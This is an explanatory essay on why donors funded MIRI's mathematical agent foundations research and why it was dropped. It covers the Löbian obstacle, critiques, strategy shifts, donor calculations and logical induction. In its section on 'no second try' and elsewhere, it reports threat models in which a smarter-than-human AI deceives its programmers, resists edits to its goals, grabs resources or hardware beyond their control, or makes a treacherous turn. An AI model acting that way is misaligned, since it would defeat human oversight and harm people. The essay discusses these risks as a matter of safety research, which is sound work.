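# Why donors funded mathematical agent foundations research at MIRI, and why the work was later dropped

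## MIRI, agent foundations and the three changes of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. From 2013 to 2024, some of its researchers used pencil-and-paper mathematics to study how an ideal reasoning machine should think and decide. Donors funded this work because they hoped it would one day help someone build a real machine safely.

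The work belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Researchers define alignment differently. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which laid out MIRI's mathematical programme, reserve the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a machine-learning paper, describes the goal as building agents that behave as their user intends. Engineers can test whether an existing program meets the second definition, while the first concerns machines that nobody had built.

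Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and trust itself or its successors, where "agent" means anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers use logic, probability theory and decision theory to produce definitions and theorems, and quite often a proof that some attractive definition cannot work. Unlike much alignment research, this work doesn't involve taking a trained model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, changing its training or instructions, and measuring whether it behaves better.

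*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the subject with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, seeing it only through the screen and acting on it only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like him. The purest case is AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in which the agent weighs every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is too large for any computer to run. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same parts as everything else, so she can alter herself or build something that replaces her. Any real machine is in Emmy's position, and no theory describes her as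 well as AIXI describes Alexei.

Soares and Fallenstein divided their agenda into three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, designing one that lets its programmers correct their mistakes, and finding a way to specify goals worth having. MIRI called work on the first challenge highly reliable agent design. It offered the most questions that mathematicians could start on immediately.

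### A program and its more capable successor

Suppose a program can write a more capable replacement for itself. How can the program establish that the replacement will pursue the same goals?

The first program cannot check its successor by predicting what it would do in every situation and looking for anything bad, because a successor whose every action could be predicted this way would be no smarter than the first program. The first program therefore has to reason in general terms, and find grounds for accepting the successor's actions without knowing what they will be. People often do something similar. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a traveller who plans the drive to a new city but leaves the individual steps on foot to a future self.

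For a decision with very high stakes, the natural standard is proof. Say that both programs act only after proving, from the same axioms, that an action is safe. The first program would then like to argue as follows: the successor acts only on what it has proved; whatever these axioms prove is true; therefore the successor's actions will be safe. The middle step is where the argument breaks. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, applies to any formal system strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". The theorem is then

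□(□P → P) → □P

If a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. For example, a system that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" must also prove that 0 = 1. A system that proves its own reliability for every statement therefore proves every statement, including false ones, so its proofs are not evidence of safety. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can't solve the problem by trusting its future selves without grounds. Demski and Garrabrant describe a "procrastination paradox", in which such an agent puts a task off forever because a later self can always do it. The positive results they reported in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a set threshold. Work on the problem continues. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.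 *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as a barrier to fully certifying a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that a real AI system might never run into this problem. They granted that practical agents would have to reason with probabilities rather than formal proofs, but replied that many of the same difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics. This reply is reasonable, but it uses one piece of theory to support another, and in 2014 no machine existed that could settle the question.

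### What a feedback loop is, and why this work lacked one

A feedback loop is a regular empirical test that shows researchers and their funders whether the work is succeeding, soon enough for them to change course. For example, a team that trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests can send it a thousand such requests and count the refusals. The count may mislead, since a model can do well on the test and badly elsewhere, but the team gets it within days, and a poor result is a reason to try something else.

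Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid. But a valid proof about an idealised agent doesn't show whether the theorem matters to the safety of any actual machine, which is what a safety donor is paying to find out. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged this gap. They wrote that a formal understanding of a safe system needs both an exact statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why that particular system solves it. The explanation, they said, would have to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems existed, which they thought might take decades. Researchers could start on the problem statement straight away, but no experiment could check it. MIRI argued that they should start anyway, because certain theoretical insights have to come before anyone can build such a system safely.

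In a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one early reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could be developed before the machines it was about. The commenter thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

When a funder can't judge research by its observable results, it can use a proxy, usually expert opinion. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried this in 2016 when it commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers. MIRI predicted beforehand that the reviewers probably would not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy could learn little from an unfavourable review. But a group that had made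 no progress would have had every reason to make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy could not tell from the reviews whether MIRI was such a group.

### From speeding AI up to trying to halt it

MIRI has changed direction several times, and the mathematics occupies only part of its history.

| Date | MIRI's main effort |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
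| About 2003 | Alignment, then under the name "Friendly AI" |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities around existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013 | Mathematical research, later under the name "agent foundations" |
| 2017 | An engineering-heavy programme, with agent foundations continuing beside it |
| December 2020 | A search for new plans, after leaders judge the 2017 programme largely a failure |
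| 2023 | Policy and public communication, with research as a lower priority |
| End of June 2024 | Policy and public communication; the Agent Foundations team leaves |

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He at first assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so the faster AI was developed, the better. After looking into the question, he decided he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to making AI safe.

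In its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) announced its new name and said it would now do only research. It had previously also run rationality training, which it had spun out as a separate organisation, and the Singularity Summit, a conference that Singularity University had acquired. It also planned to put less effort into public outreach, a decision it reversed ten years later.

*Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented MIRI's mathematical research agenda along with six supporting papers. In a July 2016 update, MIRI renamed this agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish it from a second one it was starting, on systems developed from existing machine-learning methods. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI said it would give each agenda about half of its researchers' time.

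### Why "the 2023 pivot" is shorthand

The term "2023 pivot", which people who follow the field use for MIRI's move from research to advocacy, combines decisions that MIRI made over seven years. Only the last of them ended its support for the Agent Foundations team.

The first change of course came in 2017, which MIRI later called a big transitional year. It took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming, and it would keep most of the results private. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) told donors that work on agent foundations would continue alongside the new directions, but the mathematics was no longer MIRI's top priority, six years before the supposed pivot.

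In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* quoted Nate Soares, then the executive director, as writing that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "at this point, largely failed". He described that research as an attempt to find new, practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which today's neural networks learn. This programme was separate from agent foundations, though the shared word "foundations" makes the two easy to confuse. The same update named two pieces of agent foundations work as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without fixing in advance where the agent stops and its environment begins. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may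 lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

MIRI's leaders were therefore not judging agent foundations in 2020, and MIRI continued to support it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. A MIRI employee commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) also distinguished the two efforts, calling the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and saying that a separate, ambitious research push had produced essentially nothing. This is one insider's opinion of colleagues' work, and the employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so it may not be exactly the programme that Soares had in mind.

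Still, the 2020 announcement was bad news for the mathematicians in one respect. Part of Soares's reason was that the engineering work was moving too slowly for the time left before very capable AI. That reasoning could also apply to mathematical research, and it came up again later.

In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would succeed in time without one. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described broad public communication and policy change as the top priority, but said MIRI still supported various technical research programmes.

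The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to the newsletter item *MIRI updates*, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. The item describes the departure as "parting ways", but Abram Demski, who had been out of a job for a little over a month, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. MIRI now focuses on the public. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduces a running commentary on AI news and reports on a documentary film whose cinema release MIRI had asked its readers to support.

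The research a donation supported depended on when it was given. A gift in 2015 went to an organisation that worked mainly on agent foundations. By 2019, the same gift would have mostly supported engineering research that the donor could not see.

### What it cost

MIRI was small when mathematical research was its priority. Open Philanthropy recorded that MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than its income that year, and was projected to spend $1.8–2 million in 2016. From 2019 to 2023 MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, for a total of between $29 million and $36 million. Spending was lowest in 2022 and highest in 2020, when the pandemic added the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley. It stayed in the same range after the change of strategy. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show expenses of $6.51 million for 2024,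 against revenue of $1.53 million.

These totals cover the whole organisation, including its administration, so MIRI spent less than this on agent foundations. The difference is largest in the later years, because MIRI's budget grew most after the mathematics had stopped being its main effort.

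## The argument that understanding must come before safe AI

MIRI asked donors to fund mathematics years before anyone could use it. The request made sense only if four claims were all true: the builders of a powerful AI system might not get a second try, good test results on weaker systems might not carry over to that system, engineers could not work around confusion about basic concepts, and the mathematics would take so long that researchers had to start early.

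### No second try

Engineers normally fix a faulty program by shutting it down and editing it. Soares and Fallenstein doubted this would work on a system smarter than its programmers. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the system would almost always have a reason to acquire them, including resources people are already using. It would also have a reason to stop its programmers from editing its goals, because after the edit it would no longer pursue the goals it has now. A sufficiently capable system could deceive the programmers or acquire hardware they do not control.

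Their example is a system built to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Its designers wanted it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but what counts as "anything bad" depends on a lot of shared human knowledge that nobody knows how to write down for a machine.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a long critique of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He accepted much of this premise, agreeing that some advanced systems would reach a point after which nobody could intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes in them would be catastrophic. He understood MIRI to believe that even minor mistakes were likely to be catastrophic.

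Soares replied that he would instead say that many mistakes that look small early in the design make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working at all, or make it misbehave so obviously that a careful team would refuse to release it but would not know how to fix it. He did not expect most such flaws to lead straight to catastrophe.

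This version of the premise is easier to believe but weaker. A team that can see its system misbehaving can try again for as long as it is willing to wait and no competitor releases a similar system first.

### Whether tests on weaker systems carry over

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the limits of testing with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm, which repeatedly varied designs and kept the best, found a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this design in a simulation of only the parts of the circuit that seemed relevant. Similarly, a very capable system acting in the real world may have options that nobody thought to include in a test.

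In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) added a reason that concerns training. Humans evolved under selection for leaving descendants, but we pursue a collection of things that used to go along with leaving descendants. With birth control, we can now pursue some of them without having children. Soares worried that training an AI system by gradient descent could similarly produce a system whose internal goals matched the training target during training but diverged from it later.

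In 2018, MIRI published Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional version of the dispute. The characters live in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newton's physics. Alfonso wants to point a spaceplane at the Moon and let the pilot correct its course, as pilots always have. Beth suspects that steering fins may stop working once the craft is high enough. She is right, because fins push against air, but successful flights at low altitude would not have revealed the problem.

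Dewey was more hopeful. He argued that if builders' poor understanding exposed them to many unforeseen problems, some would probably show up early, in systems too weak to do great harm. Researchers watching for them could then work out whether they needed better theory. He made an exception for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", a failure that appears only once a system is very capable.

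As a compromise, a reader of the rocket dialogue on LessWrong suggested studying systems only slightly smarter than people, behind security that only a far smarter system could break. The reader added that MIRI would probably answer that nobody has a theoretical reason to expect slightly clever systems and extremely clever ones to behave alike.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth granted that people are good at building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He argued that if this method works for AI, people will probably be all right, so most of the danger lies in cases where it fails, for example because a system's faults are hidden from the people checking it. He concluded that researchers who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on those cases.

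Wentworth's argument is a good reason not to spend everything on testing, but it doesn't show that the mathematics of ideal agents would help where testing fails. Trial and error also costs money, and more funding might help it catch more faults.

### Confusion about basic concepts

MIRI called its mathematicians' goal "deconfusion", which Soares described as becoming able to think about a subject without constantly and accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to make eight equal zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, Soares no longer was, though he was a weaker mathematician than they were, because he could learn the better concepts that others had since worked out.

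He thought that the concepts people use to discuss AI were in a similar state. Nobody worries that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, will take over the world, because it reasons only about a Go board. A dangerous system would have to reason about the real world. An ancient hunter who believed that spirits filled the forest was doing this, even though his picture of the world was badly mistaken. Soares could not say exactly what separates the hunter from AlphaGo, and a developer who can't say this can't check whether a system reasons about the real world.

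In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire a rocket out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but replies that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. MIRI studied programs that write their own successors for the same reason. Anyone who knew how to build a trustworthy successor ought to be able to handle the simplified case.

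Beth wants to raise the chance of success from about zero to something above zero. She is not demanding a mathematical guarantee that a real machine would be safe, as critics sometimes took MIRI to be doing. A theorem about a rocket in a vacuum guarantees nothing about a real launch, she explains, but it may give engineers a design that could work once they add steering jets. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, a LessWrong post that makes an earlier version of the rocket comparison, answers people who ask what accident a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows, when one has not had time to work it out. MIRI had no specific accident in mind. Soares told Dewey that any system reasoning realistically about the physical world would face this kind of uncertainty, so its designers ought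 to understand how it was reasoning.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a machine's steps follow from one another by necessity and a player's moves do not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out every possible sequence of moves as a tree and work backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too large to build, but programmers who understood it could design shortcuts and explain why the shortcuts should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to describe a similar ideal solution for intelligence in general.

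These comparisons explain the idea well, but they are poor evidence for it. Readers of the dialogue know that calculus was the missing piece, but a donor in 2018 did not know whether MIRI's mathematics was similarly necessary for safe AI or irrelevant to it. Beth more or less concedes this when she admits that it is hard to tell in advance which questions will matter. Soares and Fallenstein also acknowledged that in many fields people built working things first and found the theory afterwards, but they argued that this order is too dangerous when a mistake could cost lives.

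### Four arguments under one name

Supporters of the research sometimes meant different things when they called it necessary. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments that people had been treating as one.

The most modest argument, called incidental utility, is that the research teaches us something useful about AI safety. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these subjects, thought that decision theory could help people anticipate failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems. This argument is easy to defend, but a donor can't use it to decide whether to fund this research over something else. The deconfusion argument is that nobody can align advanced AI while confused about agency, and that becoming less confused would help even if it never led to a finished theory.

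The other two arguments require a precise theory, and they differ in how many systems it has to cover. Let P(x) mean "we can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system x will act". Under the argument from precise specification, researchers need a theory that lets them build at least one such system from the ground up:

∃x P(x)

Under the argument from prediction, they need a theory that works for whatever system anyone builds, including one whose internal reasoning nobody understands:

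∀x P(x)

The second target is much harder to reach, but a theory that reached only the first would be useful only if the people building advanced AI agreed to build it the way the theory required. Rice and Manheim found that supporters had used more than one of these arguments and had sometimes left unclear which they meant, so a donor could easily have been persuaded by one argument and funded researchers who were relying on another.

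### Whether the theory would fit real machines

Dewey mainly doubted that MIRI's theory would be useful for working AI systems. As he understood it, MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning, derived from principles that were appealing in themselves. The closest existing example was AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Dewey looked for cases where someone had used AIXI, or anything like it, to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system, and found none. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising. He also thought that engineers would have to approximate any ideal description before they could run it, and that they might lose its desirable properties by doing so.

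Soares answered that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. Machine-learning researchers regularly use Bayesian probability to justify their methods, although few of their programs carry out the exact calculations. Soares hoped that a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

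Bayesian probability theory is a fair example of abstract theory that engineers eventually used. But a donor could infer little from such examples about how often abstract theory proves useful, because nobody keeps a list of the elegant theories of reasoning that engineers never needed.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, connected his own doubts to an assumption he named "realism about rationality" in 2018. He compared momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Biologists rely just as heavily on fitness, but they cannot write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. MIRI's approach is promising if intelligence resembles momentum, but if it resembles fitness, an elegant theory of ideal agents may have little to do with any agent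 that exists. Ngo later restated the disagreement as one about how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence can teach us about the AI systems we are worried about.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that this was not what people disagreed about, and that even someone who firmly rejected realism about rationality need not think much less of MIRI-style research. This reply has some merit. Biologists who understand fitness are much less confused about living things than their predecessors were, even without an equation, and the deconfusion argument requires only that kind of progress. Ngo's comparison is a stronger objection to the two arguments that need a precise theory. Ngo later wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now held a view very close to the one he had criticised.

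### Why the work had to start early

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Beth thinks the rocket alignment problem is the most urgent one because it will probably take the most total time. A LessWrong reader pointed out that this follows only if it would be terrible for rockets to start flying before anyone had solved the problem, a condition Yudkowsky left out. The argument for starting early therefore depends on the premise that there may be no second try.

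The argument also depends on how mathematicians work. They often can't state one question until they have answered another, so hiring more people does not shorten the process much. A defender of MIRI in the same discussion added that researchers in Beth's position would find it hard to tell whether they were four years from a solution or twenty. This uncertainty is a reason to start soon, but it also means that donors have no good way to estimate whether the researchers will finish in time.

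Soares and Fallenstein considered whether an advanced AI system could do the mathematics instead, and chose problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to one. A system that has a reason to deceive its programmers is a bad choice for working out how to prevent deception. They also thought that researchers need some theory before they can state the task. One could ask a capable system for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning, because mathematicians know what ideal Bayesian reasoning is. It would have been much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" before anyone had invented probability theory.

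They admitted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but argued that making no preparations was much riskier. However, donors could also prepare by paying for research on AI systems that already existed.

### The prosaic alternative

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case for doing so and called his approach prosaic alignment. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* explains that the approach assumes developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas, by scaling up existing techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers can test their safety proposals on existing systems, such as training a system on people's judgements about which of its answers they prefer. Like MIRI, Christiano hoped to align systems far more capable than people.

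He argued that a system does not need a perfect model of human wishes to avoid disaster. Even a very rough understanding of people is enough to tell that they would not approve of being killed. A system with roughly the right idea will check with its users and avoid manipulating them, and their corrections will improve its understanding. He compared good enough behaviour to a huge crater with the right behaviour at its centre, and argued that developers only have to land somewhere inside it.

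Dewey relied heavily on this argument. He was about 75 per cent confident that other research, especially on systems that learn to reason from human examples and approval, was more promising than MIRI's. His reasons for doubt were that hardly anyone had worked on the idea, and that learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe in a system far more powerful than a person.

Soares wrote in the 2018 update that even if researchers made great progress on the usual work of making current systems robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice. But MIRI had partly hedged against being wrong by starting a machine-learning agenda in 2016.

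Donors could also support funding MIRI without believing it was probably right. A commenter in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's highly reliable agent design work*, an online discussion of the critique, quoted an argument for treating safety research as a portfolio. On this view, MIRI was worth funding because it worked from a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. If all the other groups turned out to be wrong in the same way, someone would at least have explored an alternative.

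### What language models did to the premises

The companies that build large language models have taken an approach much closer to Christiano's than to MIRI's. They train a network to predict human-written text and then adjust it using human demonstrations and ratings. The resulting systems usually understand vaguely worded requests and respond sensibly, and nobody needed a formal theory of goals or agency to build them. This is evidence against the broadest form of the claim that engineers cannot work around conceptual confusion.

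Chatbots' ability to explain what their users want is weaker evidence against what Soares and Fallenstein wrote, and does not refute it. They proposed that systems learn human intentions from data, and never expected programmers to write them out by hand. They also warned that a system could work out what its designers intended and still not pursue it, just as people understand why sex evolved and use contraception anyway. Refuting them would require knowing how a much more capable system behaves when it could get away with disregarding its designers' intentions, and no test of today's chatbots can settle this.

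Language models also make it harder to apply the kind of theory that MIRI was developing. AlphaGo's designers wrote and understood the part of the program that searches through possible moves, but they did not understand the reasoning inside the neural network that judged the positions. In a language model, nearly all the reasoning happens inside the neural network. A theory of how to build one well-understood system from the ground up won't help the developers of a language model unless they are willing to start again. Otherwise they need a theory that can handle systems nobody designed in detail, which is the much harder target that Rice and Manheim describe.

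The Löbian obstacle also remains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes approximate trust, which is closer to ordinary engineering than to the proof MIRI's researchers originally hoped for.

### A donor's estimate

Donors can turn all this into a rough calculation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano explains the value of alignment work in general as a product: the fraction of the expected future that we lose by getting alignment wrong, multiplied by how much additional effort would change that. For agent foundations it helps to split the calculation further:

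expected value = N × S × U × V

N is the chance that safe AI needs the theory. S is the chance that researchers complete the theory in time, if it is needed. U is the chance that the people building advanced AI use the theory, if it is needed and complete. V is the value at stake. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from MIRI or its donors.

| Case | N | S | U | N × S × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
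| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.45% |
| A donor who is convinced that the theory is needed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.35% |
| Builders who will not change their methods | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075% |
| Much less time | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09% |

Dewey gave about a 10 per cent chance that the research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. N and U together represent roughly the same probability, and their starting values give a similar figure of 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). He and a supporter of MIRI could therefore differ by a factor of about three on these questions and still both think the work worth some money.

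A single donor is responsible for only part of the 0.45 per cent. Suppose that a large gift raises S from 5 to 5.1 per cent. The chance that the theory is needed, finished and used then rises by 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.009 percentage points. If V is the lives of eight billion people, the gift saves 720,000 lives in expectation. Donors who also count future generations will get a far larger number.

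Nobody can check the inputs. If N, U and the gift's effect on S are each ten times too high, the true figure is a thousand times smaller, or 720 lives. A donor may still find that acceptable, but it probably changes how the gift compares with other uses of the money. The formula also leaves out possible harm. Soares and Fallenstein granted that their research might make it easier to design intelligent systems in general, although they expected it to help much more with aligned ones. A donor who doubted this would have to subtract the expected harm from the estimate.

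Shorter timelines, meaning earlier dates for very capable AI, mainly reduce S. In the last row of the table, S falls from 5 to 1 per cent, which reduces the result from 0.45 to 0.09 per cent. Shorter timelines may also reduce U, because Dewey thought that AI which arrived soon would probably resemble existing machine learning, and he expected MIRI's theory to fit such systems especially badly. N stays the same, because whether safe AI needs a theory of agency does not depend on how many years are left to find one. A donor can therefore stop funding the research while still believing it is necessary. MIRI gave a reason of this kind for parting with the Agent Foundations team in 2024.

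## What the mathematics achieved

The most complete result that donors paid for is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI's other work from these years consists of partial results, new definitions and carefully stated open problems.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Someone who knows a program and its input exactly may still be unsure what the program will output. This is an example of logical uncertainty. They can settle it by thinking for longer, whereas they would have to look at a tossed coin to know how it landed.

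Standard probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the calculation. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit would give φ a probability of about 10 per cent, which breaks the rule. Statisticians had known about this problem since at least 1950.

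*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, while a slow mechanical process adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

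Traders then bet against the reasoner. Each trader is a computer program that reads the prices so far and calculates how many shares to buy or sell. It must run in polynomial time, so its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

To judge a trader on day n, take every way of marking statements true or false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the statements proved so far. Call each of these a possible world W, and let V(n, W) be the value of the trader's cash and shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if the set of all values

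V(n, W), for every day n and every world W still possible on that day,

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can gain without bound while risking only a fixed amount. A market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

This criterion relaxes a standard from an older argument for probability theory, which holds that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. That standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can beat the reasoner by knowing one mathematical fact that the reasoner hasn't worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only bookmakers who also have limited time.

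### A trader that exploits bad prices

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but nobody has a general proof of this. Statement n is "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program on input n proves statement n, but the proof only arrives on day 10n. Suppose also that the market prices every unproved statement at 60 cents.

A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, and then buy another:

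| Day | What the trader does | Net worth if its current share proves worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys statement 1 for $0.60 | −$0.60 |
| 10 | Collects $1 on statement 1, buys statement 10 for $0.60 | −$0.20 |
| 100 | Collects $1 on statement 10, buys statement 100 for $0.60 | $0.20 |
| 1,000 | Collects $1 on statement 100, buys statement 1,000 for $0.60 | $0.60 |

The trader gains 40 cents each time and never risks more than its first 60 cents, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor can't have prices like these. Its price for statement n on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even though the proof comes much later. In effect, the reasoner has to notice that the statements keep turning out true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

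A trader can also profit without learning whether any particular statement is true. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of φ and ψ is true, but no proof of either one. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof is found, the shares are worth at least $10 in every possible world. To prevent this, the reasoner must keep the prices of related statements consistent.

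### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had proposed for good reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two: a computer can carry it out, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They proved that ten more follow. Because they didn't have to design for those ten, this is the best evidence that the no-exploitation criterion captures something real about good reasoning. No algorithm could have all 17, because some contradict each other.

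One of the ten is that the prices settle down and, in the limit, obey the ordinary laws of probability. Another concerns statements that look random to any efficient program. If the distant digits of π look random in this way, a logical inductor learns to give each claim that such a digit is a 7 a probability of about 10 per cent. It is also well calibrated. If it repeatedly gives statements a probability of about 80 per cent, and the proportion of them that are true settles down, it settles at 80 per cent.

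Statements about the market itself were harder to handle. One example is "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise a share is worth nothing. If traders bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any price above it, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so that between buying and selling there is a price at which the trader does neither. For a series of such statements, the prices converge to 50 cents.

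### Why nobody can use the algorithm

The algorithm combines traders into one giant trader. On day n it takes the first n traders from a list of all the polynomial-time ones, limits how much each can lose, and gives less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true, so the giant trader's total gains stay below $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the giant trader would gain without limit too, so no single trader can.

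A theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by trying every possible list of prices in turn. It checks each list against every combination of true and false for the statements in that day's orders. With 100 statements, each list has to be checked against 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than a million trillion trillion.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program, however fast the computer running it, can calculate for every provable statement how long a logical inductor will take to give it a probability above a chosen level. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which logicians have shown to be impossible. The theorems therefore guarantee that the reasoner will eventually behave well, but an engineer can't use them to find out whether it already does.

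Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They hoped that AI scientists could design practical methods that approximate an ideal whose behaviour they understood, especially for systems that reason about themselves. Their model for this approach was Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer could represent and favours the simple ones. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, but many practical machine-learning methods also combine many predictors and reward the accurate ones. This resemblance is encouraging, but it doesn't show that engineers got the idea from Solomonoff.

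To use logical induction in a real system, someone would still have to find a fast approximation and show which of the guarantees hold for it. They would also have to add a way of making decisions, because a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. It also can't prioritize the statements that matter most for a decision.

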